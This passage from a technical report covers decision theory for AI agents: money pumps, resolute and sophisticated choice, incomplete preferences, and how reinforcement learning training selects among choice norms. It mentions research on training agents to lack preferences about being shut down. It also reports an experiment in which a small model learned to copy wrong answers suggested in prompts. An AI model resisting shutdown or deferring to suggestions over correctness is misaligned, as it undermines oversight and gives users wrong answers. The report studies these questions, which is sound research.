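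This does not constrain the agent when it chooses between A and B, because at the start it could have a 2/3 chance of A or a 2/3 chance of B, but could not have either for certain.

The condition does have an effect in a different tree. Suppose the agent values a guaranteed sum, a little under $1 million, exactly as much as B, at 0.93. At the start it can take B or toss a coin. Tails gives it the sum, and heads lets it choose between the sum and B. Tossing the coin and taking the sum either way is worth 0.93, the same as taking B at the start. B is therefore as good as anything available at the start, so weak consequentialism requires it to be acceptable after heads. But by Buchak's rule, tossing the coin and taking B after heads is worth only 0.83. An agent that combines her rule with Machina's will therefore insist on the sum after heads, which violates weak consequentialism.

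Gul and Lantto prove that weak consequentialism is equivalent to *betweenness*, which says that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. They assume that the agent's choices in trees fit a single continuous ranking of lotteries, and that it prefers better chances of better prizes. Betweenness is weaker than independence, so an agent can satisfy weak consequentialism without maximizing expected utility.

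It even leaves room for the agent in the running example. Buchak's rule violates betweenness, but her rule is only one way to extend the agent's values to gambles with several prizes. Another is to divide a gamble's expected utility by one plus its chance of paying nothing:

V = EU / (1 + probability of nothing).

For a single prize with probability p, this gives p × u(prize)/(2 − p), the formula used so far. The coin toss followed by B is then worth 0.93, as betweenness requires. An agent with this rule prefers A when the choice stands alone and B after the 1/3 risk, and it satisfies Gul and Lantto's condition.

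The mother does not satisfy it, since she is indifferent about which child gets the prize but prefers the toss. Gul and Lantto attribute this to concerns about fairness when a prize can't be divided, and suggest that such cases are less relevant to a theory of choice under uncertainty.

Two further conditions are equivalent to betweenness under the same assumptions. One requires that an agent can combine parts of equally good best strategies on different branches without ending up worse off. Suppose a commuter has two strategies tied for best. One is to drive in rain and cycle in sun, and the other is to take the bus in rain and walk in sun. Driving in rain and walking in sun must then be just as good. This matters for Machina's rule because C includes whatever the agent would have chosen on the branches it didn't reach. Without the condition, an agent may have to know what it would have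 done in the rain before it can decide what to do in the sun.

The other condition is that the agent acts as an expected utility maximizer in each tree, with a utility function that may change from tree to tree. Under the formula above, $1 million and $3 million can keep their utilities of 1 and 2.8 in both versions of the choice between A and B. When the choice stands alone, getting nothing then has a utility of −1, so A beats B by 1.00 to 0.90. When the choice follows the 1/3 risk, getting nothing has a utility of −0.56, so B beats A by 1.12 to 1.00. Anyone who saw the agent in only one of the two trees would think it was an updating expected utility maximizer.

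Gul and Lantto also argue that such preferences needn't be much harder to act on. They describe a search that compares expected utilities in rounds, halving the margin of error each time. With prizes from $0 to $3 million, the only options left after ten rounds are worth within about $3,000 of the best one.

### Telling Machina's agent from a resolute chooser

Lotito treats Machina's agent and the resolute chooser as substantially the same, and Machina himself counted resolute choice among the forerunners of his approach. Both take B in the running example, and neither pays to bind itself to B. But one relies on a plan and the other on a remembered risk, so changing the plan or the risk alone separates them:

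| Situation at the choice | Resolute chooser | Machina's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the 1/3 risk and planned to take B | B | B |
| Survived the risk but never made a plan | A | B |
| Has a plan to take B but no memory of the risk | B | A |
| Faces A and B from the beginning, with no plan | A | A |

The second row describes an agent that learns about the choice only after the chance event. It knows that it has survived a 1/3 risk of getting nothing, but it had no chance to make a plan. A resolute chooser therefore has no plan to follow and takes A. If it instead follows the plan it would have made, it takes B, but it is then closer to an updateless agent. In the third row, someone erases the agent's memory of the risk but leaves the instruction to take B. Starting an agent at the choice with that instruction already in place has the same effect.

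An unexpected offer would also help distinguish Machina's agent from a resolute chooser. Suppose that on arrival someone offers the agent a certain $1.1 million in place of B, and that its utility rises linearly between $1 million and $3 million. Machina's agent refuses, because it values a 2/3 chance of $1.1 million at only 0.545, against 0.56 for B. A resolute chooser accepts if its plan doesn't cover the offer and it reconsiders from its current position, because it then values $1.1 million at 1.09 and B at only 0.93.

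The basic evidence for either kind of agent would be that it chooses differently between the same options depending on whether a risk came first. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested people for this. One group chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. The other groups faced the same choice only if they first survived a 3/4 risk of getting nothing. In one of these groups, each person picked one of eight squares on a screen, six of them losing. In the other, each person picked six of eight squares, one after another, with only one losing square, which gave the same overall chance of survival. Each person faced only one task for real money, since paying for one of several tasks at random would have changed the decision tree.

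If people's preferences show the common ratio effect and follow Machina's rule, those who survived the risk should take the gamble more often, and equally often in both groups. Research on mood suggests the opposite, because people who feel lucky may become more cautious when the stakes seem serious. Cubitt and colleagues found no evidence that the earlier risk affected choices in either direction. They also mention a study of contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal?*, whose willingness to take risks seemed to vary with their earlier luck, but that study couldn't compare contestants who faced the same choice after different histories.

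The experiment does not support Machina's rule as a description of people, though trained agents could behave differently. It also was not designed to distinguish his agent from a resolute chooser, since someone who planned to gamble before picking a square would also gamble more often afterwards. An experimenter could distinguish the two by revealing the choice only after subjects had picked their squares. With a software agent, the experimenter could also erase the record of either the risk or the plan and rerun the same choice.

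## Agents with incomplete preferences

The sophisticated planner, the resolute chooser and Machina's agent can all rank any two prospects, so their preferences are complete. They depart from expected utility by violating independence, but an agent can also do so by violating completeness. Whether a money pump works against an agent with incomplete preferences is important because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

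### Gaps and ties

Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg tests whether they are indifferent. If they were, they will now prefer the egg with the dollar. If they still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and their preferences are incomplete. The example comes from Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), a forum post about a common argument for AI risk.

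A standard way to model a gap is to give the agent several utility functions. It prefers one prospect to another only if none of the functions ranks the first lower and at least one ranks it higher. Suppose one function values the album at $500 more than the egg, and another at $500 less. If $1 is added to the egg, the first function still ranks the album higher, but if $600 is added, both functions rank the egg higher.

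Theorists have doubted completeness since the beginnings of modern decision theory, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). An arbitrary choice between two options may reflect either a gap in preferences or indifference, so the fact that people do choose in the end, which defenders of completeness often cite, does not show that their preferences are complete. Leonard Savage was already discussing in 1954 how hard it is to tell gaps from indifference. Gustafsson adds that the difference matters only if it shows up somewhere in behavior, since relabeling all of an expected utility maximizer's ties as gaps would make it no easier to exploit. He therefore treats insensitivity to small changes in the options as the mark of a gap.

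He also distinguishes having a gap from not having compared two options yet. An agent's preferences can be complete if it would reach a ranking whenever it compared two options, just as a calculator has a procedure for finding every sum without storing them all.

### Trading down to a worse egg

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump against a preferential gap. It consists of two offers. The agent starts with the egg and knows both offers in advance.

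```
first offer
 ├─ keep the egg ── egg
 └─ swap for the album ── second offer
                           ├─ keep the album ── album
                           └─ swap back ── egg, minus $1
```

The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept the first offer. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept the second. It then has the egg and is a dollar poorer, although it could have kept the egg for free.

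The agent doesn't have to end up with this result. It could refuse either offer without acting against a preference, and whoever runs the pump may merely swap an album for an egg. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to make money, but he thinks that paying for the egg is irrational. He places the mistake in the first swap, because by the second the egg is no longer available for free. He concludes that a rational agent doesn't give up the egg if doing so could lead to a worse egg and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg.

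This precaution exposes the agent to a longer pump that does force a loss. The agent again starts with the egg, and it receives up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The cautious agent reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it might keep the egg or take the album minus $1, since it prefers neither. Declining the third offer could therefore leave it with the album minus $1, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to the album, so it would swap for the album. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Declining the first offer could then leave it with the egg minus $2, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So the agent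 pays the dollar at the first offer, though it could have kept the egg without paying by declining all four.

### Thornley's argument

Writers on AI risk have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must either behave as an expected utility maximizer or pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them shows this.

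Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to the four axioms and doesn't involve domination. Savage's theorem is similar, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive.

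A commenter on Thornley's post objected that theorems about coherence obviously exist, even if they don't prove the practical conclusion, and asked for an example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Whether these results are called coherence theorems matters little. Hammond's theorem, for instance, derives expected utility from conditions on behavior across decision trees, but violating those conditions doesn't always produce a loss. The request for an example is fairer, since showing that such an agent is possible doesn't show that anyone will build one.

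That leaves money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions. Thornley rejects the assumption that an agent with incomplete preferences will ignore the options it has already turned down. Such an agent could instead follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has turned down. In the two-offer pump, an agent following this rule keeps the album once it has given up the egg.

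The rule also protects the agent from the four-offer pump. An agent that has turned down the album won't take the album minus a dollar, so at the fourth offer it keeps the egg. At the third it can safely choose either the egg or the album. At the second it refuses to pay $2, because it has already refused to pay $1. At the first offer, it foresees that declining leads to the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg minus a dollar, so it has no reason to pay.

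The rule never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the decision tree and it predicts its own later choices. Suppose the agent passed up X and now faces Y and Z. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if it ruled out one of them, say Y, as worse than X while the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. The agent would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X and taken X.

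### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) turned this idea into a formal choice rule and proved when it works. He built on *Strong Maximality*, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent first eliminates every option it likes less than another. It then eliminates anything it regards as exactly as good as an eliminated option, and repeats this until it can eliminate nothing more. Bradley proved that at least one option always survives if and only if the agent's preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

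Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality* adds a memory. A plan is acceptable at some point of a tree if it meets two conditions:

- it survives Strong Maximality among the plans still available;
- no other surviving plan was acceptable earlier when this one was not.

At the second offer of the simple pump, both the album and the egg minus a dollar meet the first condition. But of the plans leading to these two outcomes, only the one ending with the album was acceptable at the start, because the egg was then available without losing a dollar. So the agent keeps the album.

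Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if they never even permit one. When the agent knows the whole tree and there are no chance events, Suzumura consistency makes even a short-sighted agent unexploitable. To be opportunistic, the agent also needs to look ahead and use the dynamic rule. He obtained this result for all three norms:

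- A naive chooser that uses the rule is opportunistic, and remains so with chance events if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated planner is opportunistic even without that restriction. Backward induction with plain Strong Maximality isn't enough, because it compares options one point at a time.
- A resolute chooser is opportunistic by construction, since it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

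So these agents don't need a particular norm to avoid loss, as long as they break ties in the right way. The results with chance events assume that the agent's preferences stay stable and that it evaluates plans by their expected value under each of its utility functions. They show that an agent can avoid loss without complete preferences, but they don't extend to agents that violate independence, such as the one that values gambles at g(p) × u(prize).

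### A plan that only breaks ties

McClennen's resolute chooser takes B, which it values at 0.93 when the time comes to choose, and passes up A, which it values at 1.00. An agent that follows Thornley's or Petersen's rule keeps the album and passes up the egg minus a dollar, which it doesn't prefer to the album, so it doesn't need willpower, a revised preference or a way to bind itself. Jaffray's veto procedure allows B only if the later self tolerates a loss of 0.07, but it allows the plan to keep the album even if the later self tolerates no loss.

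The agent does give up separability. If it faced the choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar as a new problem, it might take either. But its history affects its choice only where a new choice would have been arbitrary. A plan that only breaks ties can't prevent the losses of an agent with circular preferences, or of one that pays to bind itself to B, because strict preferences cause those losses.

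Gustafsson accepts that his main complaint about resolute choice, that it requires acting against one's preferences, doesn't apply here. But he objects that a lapsed plan gives no reason for a choice, even as a tie-breaker. Suppose the agent planned to keep the egg and has reached the last of the four offers. Its only reason not to plan on the album minus a dollar was that it could have had the album for free, and it no longer can. If it now takes the album minus a dollar, it is hard to say what mistake it is making at that moment.

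Gustafsson is probably right that taking the worse album would not be irrational, but his money pump needs more than that. The agent pays at the first offer because it can't rule out taking the worse album at the last one. It can rule that out if it reliably breaks ties in favor of its plan and knows this about itself. Gustafsson replies that the first choice remains irrational however confident the agent is, but his argument for this again assumes separability. For predicting behavior, it is enough that an agent can have this habit, which doesn't make it worse off by its own standards.

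### The pizza contract

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also lose by refusing trades. Suppose it has the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If it trades only when it prefers what it is offered, it refuses the first swap and misses the dollar.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such losses push agents toward complete preferences. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences as a good model of markets and committees, but Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him otherwise. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

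| Utility to | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, so both could gain if each gave up a veto. To make the bargain fair, they may have to decide part of it at random.

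Suppose John and David get one offer each evening. On 30 evenings they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on 60 they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. John gives up his veto on the first swap, and David gives up his veto on the second if a coin lands heads. On average, they swap mushroom for anchovy on 30 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 30. They then have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni instead of mushroom on 30 evenings, which gains each of them 30 units of utility.

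Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is possible whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of those two. Once no such contracts remain, the preferences fit a utility function. They present this as a sketch, and note that the parties may fail to agree if they expect different offers.

Thornley replied that the gain comes from the veto rule, which is short-sighted. An agent that expects an offer of pepperoni after anchovy can accept anchovy for that reason, without completing its preferences. If it is unsure what offers will come, it can treat accepting anchovy as a lottery over what might follow. If it can't look ahead at all, it won't notice what it missed, so it won't be motivated to change.

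He added that completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent doesn't always help. Suppose that half the time, choosing the album would lead to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, and half the time, choosing the egg would lead to an offer of the album plus a dollar. An agent that picks the egg with probability p misses the better version of what it picked with probability

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. If the first case comes up 60% of the time, always choosing the album reduces this to 40%. Reducing it further requires foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid the loss while keeping its gaps.

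Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get, and that small decision trees understate how many trades are possible in a realistic environment. The pizza example supports him on one point. If John and David chose a complete policy at the outset, knowing how often each offer would come, they would reject always using their vetoes, since the contract is better for both. But a single expected utility maximizer might also choose the contract if its utility were twice David's plus John's. It would value mushroom at 4 and anchovy and pepperoni at 7 each, so it would always swap mushroom for anchovy and could toss a coin between anchovy and pepperoni.

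More generally, if an agent with finitely many utility functions and one set of probabilities can randomize among its plans in a finite decision tree, every undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of those functions. As Thornley says, the agent can avoid domination without changing its preferences, but if it does, its behavior in that tree will match that of some expected utility maximizer.

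Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network during training), could optimize an agent's preferences beforehand. Thornley accepts that this might make complete preferences hard to avoid. But training could instead remove a short-sighted agent's losses by teaching it to look ahead.

### Trammelling

Thornley's rule may seem to complete an agent's preferences gradually. Each time the agent turns down an option, it has to treat more options as unacceptable, so after enough choices it might act as if it could rank every option. Critics call this *trammelling*.

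Petersen and Eric Chen, his coauthor for this part of the argument, deny that it happens when the agent has foreseen the possible continuations of the tree. A hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might set off toward the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule picked arbitrarily and could as easily have gone to the water. In the same way, Dynamic Strong Maximality leaves several plans acceptable at the start, and following one doesn't make the others worse.

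Wentworth objected that this moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences favoring that plan, and safety depends on what the agent does. Petersen replied that the set of acceptable plans also affects behavior, because it determines whether the agent would give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another. He added that anyone who inferred a preference for hay from one trip would make bad predictions about the next. That is a good answer if the mule starts afresh on each trip. Within a single tree, the weighted sums above support Wentworth's objection.

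Unexpected offers complicate the rule. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, believing that to be its last choice, and is then offered the egg minus a dollar. Petersen extends his rule so that the agent never takes something when it knows it could have had something better. The agent must therefore keep the album, although it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. This is genuine trammelling, but Petersen proves that it has a limit in trees without chance events. If the options are divided into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes, then however large the tree grows, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

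The division into classes is a strong assumption. The egg and the album don't satisfy it, because the agent can compare the egg plus $600 with both the egg and the album, but can't compare the egg with the album. The limit therefore applies only to preference gaps that no improvement to an option can close. Thornley's proposal to train agents that lack preferences between earlier and later shutdown requires gaps of this kind, though Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such solutions greatly reduce performance.

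### Costs that don't involve a pump

Incomplete preferences can conflict with plausible principles about risk even if nobody can exploit them. Suppose one of an agent's utility functions counts only apples and the other counts only oranges. The agent can have one apple and one orange, or toss a coin to get either three apples or three oranges. The toss has an expected value of 1.5 on each function and the pair is worth 1, so the agent prefers the toss. Yet it doesn't prefer either outcome of the toss to the pair.

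Harvey Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that such conflicts are hard to avoid. His principle of *Negative Dominance* says that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle is incompatible with independence when the agent has incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes. Lederman would give up independence. Petersen's results for trees with chance events would then no longer protect the agent, so keeping its preferences incomplete might expose it to money pumps that exploit violations of independence.

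It is also unclear how such an agent should choose when it doesn't know which option is which. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to take it. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, so either choice seems acceptable. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent must prefer the left box. Petersen's agent would prefer it too, because the dollar raises the box's expected value on every utility function.

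### How to detect a gap

An agent that swaps the egg for the album, swaps back, and then refuses the album plus a dollar looks as if it has a gap. But an expected utility maximizer that likes the egg best could do the same if it had no reason to avoid the detour. A single run is weak evidence, so an experimenter would need to reset the agent and vary the options. The table compares an expected utility maximizer that is indifferent between the egg and the album with an agent that has a gap and follows Petersen's rule:

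| Choice | Indifferent maximizer | Agent with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Egg or album, as a new problem | Either | Either |
| Egg plus $1 or album, as a new problem | Egg plus $1 | Either |
| Egg minus $1 or album, as a new problem | Album | Either |
| Egg minus $1 or album, after swapping the egg for the album | Album | Album |

The second and third rows reveal the gap. In the last row, which is the money pump itself, the two agents behave identically.

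A maximizer that makes random errors would also choose differently on different runs. To rule this out, the experimenter can keep adding money to the egg. The noisy maximizer should pick the egg a little more often with each increase. An agent that has the two utility functions described earlier and breaks ties at random should show no change until the sum passes $500. Gaps are much harder to find in records of choices that the researcher didn't set up. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard when the researcher doesn't control the menus.

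## What training selects, and when it cannot tell the norms apart

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grade normally depends only on what the agent did and what resulted, so two norms that produce the same behavior get the same grade. An experimenter can reset the agent and vary its options to identify its norm, but training includes that comparison only if the training situations happen to provide it.

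### What one step changes

A toy model by the research group Geodesic shows the mechanism in a simple form. The policy has one adjustable number for each action, and a higher number makes the action more likely. On average, a training step changes an action's number in proportion to

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, r(a) is the action's average score, and r̄ is the policy's average score over all its actions. An action gains if it scores above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

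Suppose an agent trains on the tree in which a 1/3 risk of getting nothing comes before the choice between A, the sure million, and B, the gamble. Each attempt's score is the utility of its prize, which is 0, 1 or 2.8. Among attempts that reach the choice, A scores 1 and B averages 1.4. If the policy takes each option half the time, the average score at the choice is 1.2, so training makes B more common. The size of the training update doesn't depend on whether the agent took B because it had planned to, because it remembered the 1/3 risk, or because it liked the odds.

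A norm can still spread through the behavior it produces. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) calls a computation inside an AI that influences its actions a "cognitive pattern". A norm could be such a pattern, and a training step that makes B more likely may do so by strengthening whatever computation led to B. Similarly, when developers copy agents and select among the copies, what persists depends on what the selection environment rewards, as *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues.

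### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact expression for how much a trait spreads in one training step. A trait can be anything measurable in an attempt, such as whether the agent took B. Let P(x, a) be the probability that the agent meets situation x and responds with a, and let s(x, a) be the amount of the trait in that attempt. The trait's level is the average of s under P, T = E[s].

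A training step changes P to P′. The ratio ω = P′/P is the factor by which the step multiplied an attempt's probability. Its average under the old probabilities is 1, because the new probabilities also add up to 1. If the step also changes the amount of the trait in an attempt from s to s + Δs, then

ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]
 = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] + E[ωΔs]
 = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when attempts that show more of the trait tend to become more likely. The transmission term measures changes in the trait within a given attempt. It is zero for traits observable in behavior, because an attempt that takes B still takes B after the network changes. It can be nonzero for a feature inside the network, because the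 changed network may process the same attempt differently.

For example, suppose the agent takes B in half of the attempts that reach the choice, and one step raises this to 55%. Then ω is 1.1 for B and 0.9 for A. With s equal to 1 for B and 0 for A, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, which matches the increase from 50% to 55%.

The same step can spread a trait that doesn't affect the score. Suppose the agent writes down a plan in 70% of the attempts where it takes B and 30% of those where it takes A, and the step doesn't change these rates. Plans then rise from 50% of attempts to 52%, even if writing them has no influence on the choice. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". A norm might therefore spread because it accompanies successful behavior, even if it doesn't cause that behavior.

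They first tested the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The score depended on a hidden quality of each response. The trait was correlated with this quality but had no effect on the score. Over 2,000 training steps, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. A trait that no response displayed could not change.

In the next experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. In five conditions, each question came with a suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A sixth condition, the control, had no suggestions. The score depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 steps, with 16 new questions per step and eight responses to each question.

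To measure how far the model followed suggestions, they gave it 512 test questions with two different wrong suggestions and calculated how much more often it picked a wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer than when it suggested the other one. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up copying almost every wrong suggestion. This difference ended near zero in the control condition and when training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time. In every condition, the average change calculated from the Price equation finished within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always copying.

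The last experiment tracked features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on word problems. Soubki and colleagues chose 15 features: five that correlated with correct answers at the start, five that correlated with wrong ones, and five that had almost no correlation with either. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, which made the transmission term zero. Over 20 steps in each of three runs, the calculated changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. The features changed mostly in the first three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

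The Price equation is true by definition, so these results are less surprising than they look. The experiments show that researchers can estimate selection accurately from samples, not that the equation predicts the outcome of training. Soubki and colleagues call it a method of accounting, because calculating ω requires the network after the step.

The equation is still useful for thinking about norms. If all of an agent's attempts reflect the same norm, that norm can't gain on any alternative, because selection has no variation to act on. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the similar point that exploration determines which behaviors and motivations are scored at all. When attempts reflect different norms, the score can favor one only if the norms lead to different behavior, or if one of them accompanies something else that scores well.

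A norm is also harder to select than a single action, because an agent reveals it only through its choices in different situations. An agent that takes B after the 1/3 risk could be a resolute chooser or an expected utility maximizer, since the two choose differently only when the choice is offered without that risk first.

### When all the norms give the same policy

Much of reinforcement learning uses a scoring method that makes the norms indistinguishable. The agent's total score is the sum of its rewards, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ, which is at most 1. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, compare four kinds of policy:

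- An *optimal* policy has the highest possible expected score from every state.
- A *resolute* policy always does what is best when delays count from the start of the episode.
- A *naive* policy always makes the first move of some plan that looks best when delays count from now, whether or not it will complete the plan.
- A *sophisticated* policy always makes the best move when delays count from now, given what it will actually do later.

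They prove that under this exponential discounting, a policy that meets any one of the four definitions meets all of them. This holds for the same reason as Strotz's result about saving. Waiting multiplies the value of everything still ahead by the same factor, so the norms all lead to the same choices.

Their gym example shows what happens under a different discount. An agent can buy a gym membership, which gives a reward of −1, or go home for 0. If it buys, it can then exercise for −16 and enjoy the benefits a step later for 30, or go home for 0. Suppose a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the start, buying and exercising is worth

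−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it beats going home. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

| Policy | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes straight home | 0 |
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | −1 |

With exponential discounting, agents following the three norms can't behave differently in this way. If γ is 0.9, exercising is worth 11 at the gym and the whole plan is worth 8.9 at the start, so all three agents buy and exercise. If γ is 0.5, the values are −1 and −1.5, so all three go home.

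A resolute policy may also need information that naive and sophisticated policies can do without. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. If it faces the choice immediately, the rewards are worth 2 and 1.5 under the same hyperbolic weights. If it reaches the choice after two steps, they are worth 0.67 and 0.75, valued from the start. A resolute policy must therefore choose differently in the same state depending on how the agent got there, so a network that observes only the current state can't follow such a policy. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment with a fixed limit on episode length, some naive policy and some sophisticated policy need only the current state.

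The theorem requires a policy to be optimal in every state, including those it never reaches, but training puts no direct pressure on behavior in unreached states. If γ is 0.55 in the gym example, exercising would be worth 0.5 to an agent already at the gym, but that would not be enough to justify buying a membership. A policy that always goes home therefore gets the best possible score, whether it would be naive, sophisticated or neither at the gym.

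Skalse and Abate also show that observers face a related problem. Even unlimited observation of an agent's behavior in one environment can leave its rewards too uncertain to predict what an agent with the same rewards that discounts differently would do.

Their theorem covers only delay, but a chance event has the same effect if the score is an average over attempts, because both scale the value of every later option equally. The norms can differ only if the agent's own preferences or the training score depend on risk in some other way.

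### Two trees as a training problem

The agent with the function g has preferences of this kind. The scores below were calculated for this report from the example's invented numbers, not measured in an experiment. Half of the training episodes present A and B directly, and half present them after the 1/3 risk. An agent that always chooses the same way in the same situation can follow one of four policies. One column scores each episode by the utility of the prize and averages over episodes. The other applies the function g to the agent's prospects at the start of each tree and averages the two results.

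| Direct choice | After the 1/3 risk | Agents that choose this way | Average of u | Average of g-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | Expected utility maximizer | 1.17 | 0.747 |
| B | A | None of those considered | 1.03 | 0.717 |
| A | B | Resolute chooser, Machina's agent | 0.97 | 0.780 |
| A | A | Naive chooser, sophisticated planner | 0.83 | 0.750 |

When the score is expected u, the expected utility maximizer does best. The resolute chooser with the function g gets the best available score after the risk but loses 0.4 in every direct choice.

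In the direct choice, the agent's preference for certainty lowers its expected score even though nobody exploits it. In this example, that loss is much larger than the loss to a seller who charges 0.01 to bind the agent to B, although the usual argument about AI risk emphasizes losses to an exploiter. The next table adds an episode with that offer. The three agents on the right all use the function g.

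| Expected u in each situation | Expected utility maximizer | Resolute chooser | Sophisticated planner | Naive chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After the 1/3 risk | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After the 1/3 risk, with an offer to bind | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Training on direct choices alone can select against the function g but can't distinguish the three norms. Training on only the tree with the 1/3 risk can distinguish the resolute chooser from the other two, but not from the expected utility maximizer. Of the three situations, only the offer to bind lets the sophisticated planner outscore the naive chooser. Machina's agent gets the same score as the resolute chooser in all three, so training on them can't separate the two.

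Larger differences are also easier for an algorithm to detect. In the direct choice, B's advantage of 0.4 equals the standard error of the comparison after about 12 attempts with each option. When a policy that pays the 0.01 fee is compared with one that declines it and takes B, reaching the same point requires about 35,000 independent attempts with each policy, because the outcome of the gamble varies by so much more than the fee. Each run of the experiment on arithmetic suggestions used only 12,800 responses in total. So training may teach an agent to take good gambles long before teaching it not to pay for a commitment that it could have made itself. This supports Bales's view that the pressure against exploitation is strongest where the stakes are high and the situation is common.

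If each tree is scored separately, by the agent's own g-value at the start of that tree, the resolute chooser does best. If the score is instead the g-value of the agent's whole prospect before it knows which tree it will face, g favors B in both trees, as in the earlier example of the planner that rewrites itself. Scores that depend on risk in this way also need a different training method, because a single attempt reveals a prize but not its probability.

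The sophisticated planner does not do best under either score, but a training method that scores each later choice on its own naturally produces it. If the algorithm applies g afresh at the choice between A and B, training makes the agent take A. If the algorithm then scores the earlier move given what the agent will do later, training teaches the agent to pay the fee that binds it to B. This follows Skalse and Abate's definition of a sophisticated policy, applied to risk instead of delay.

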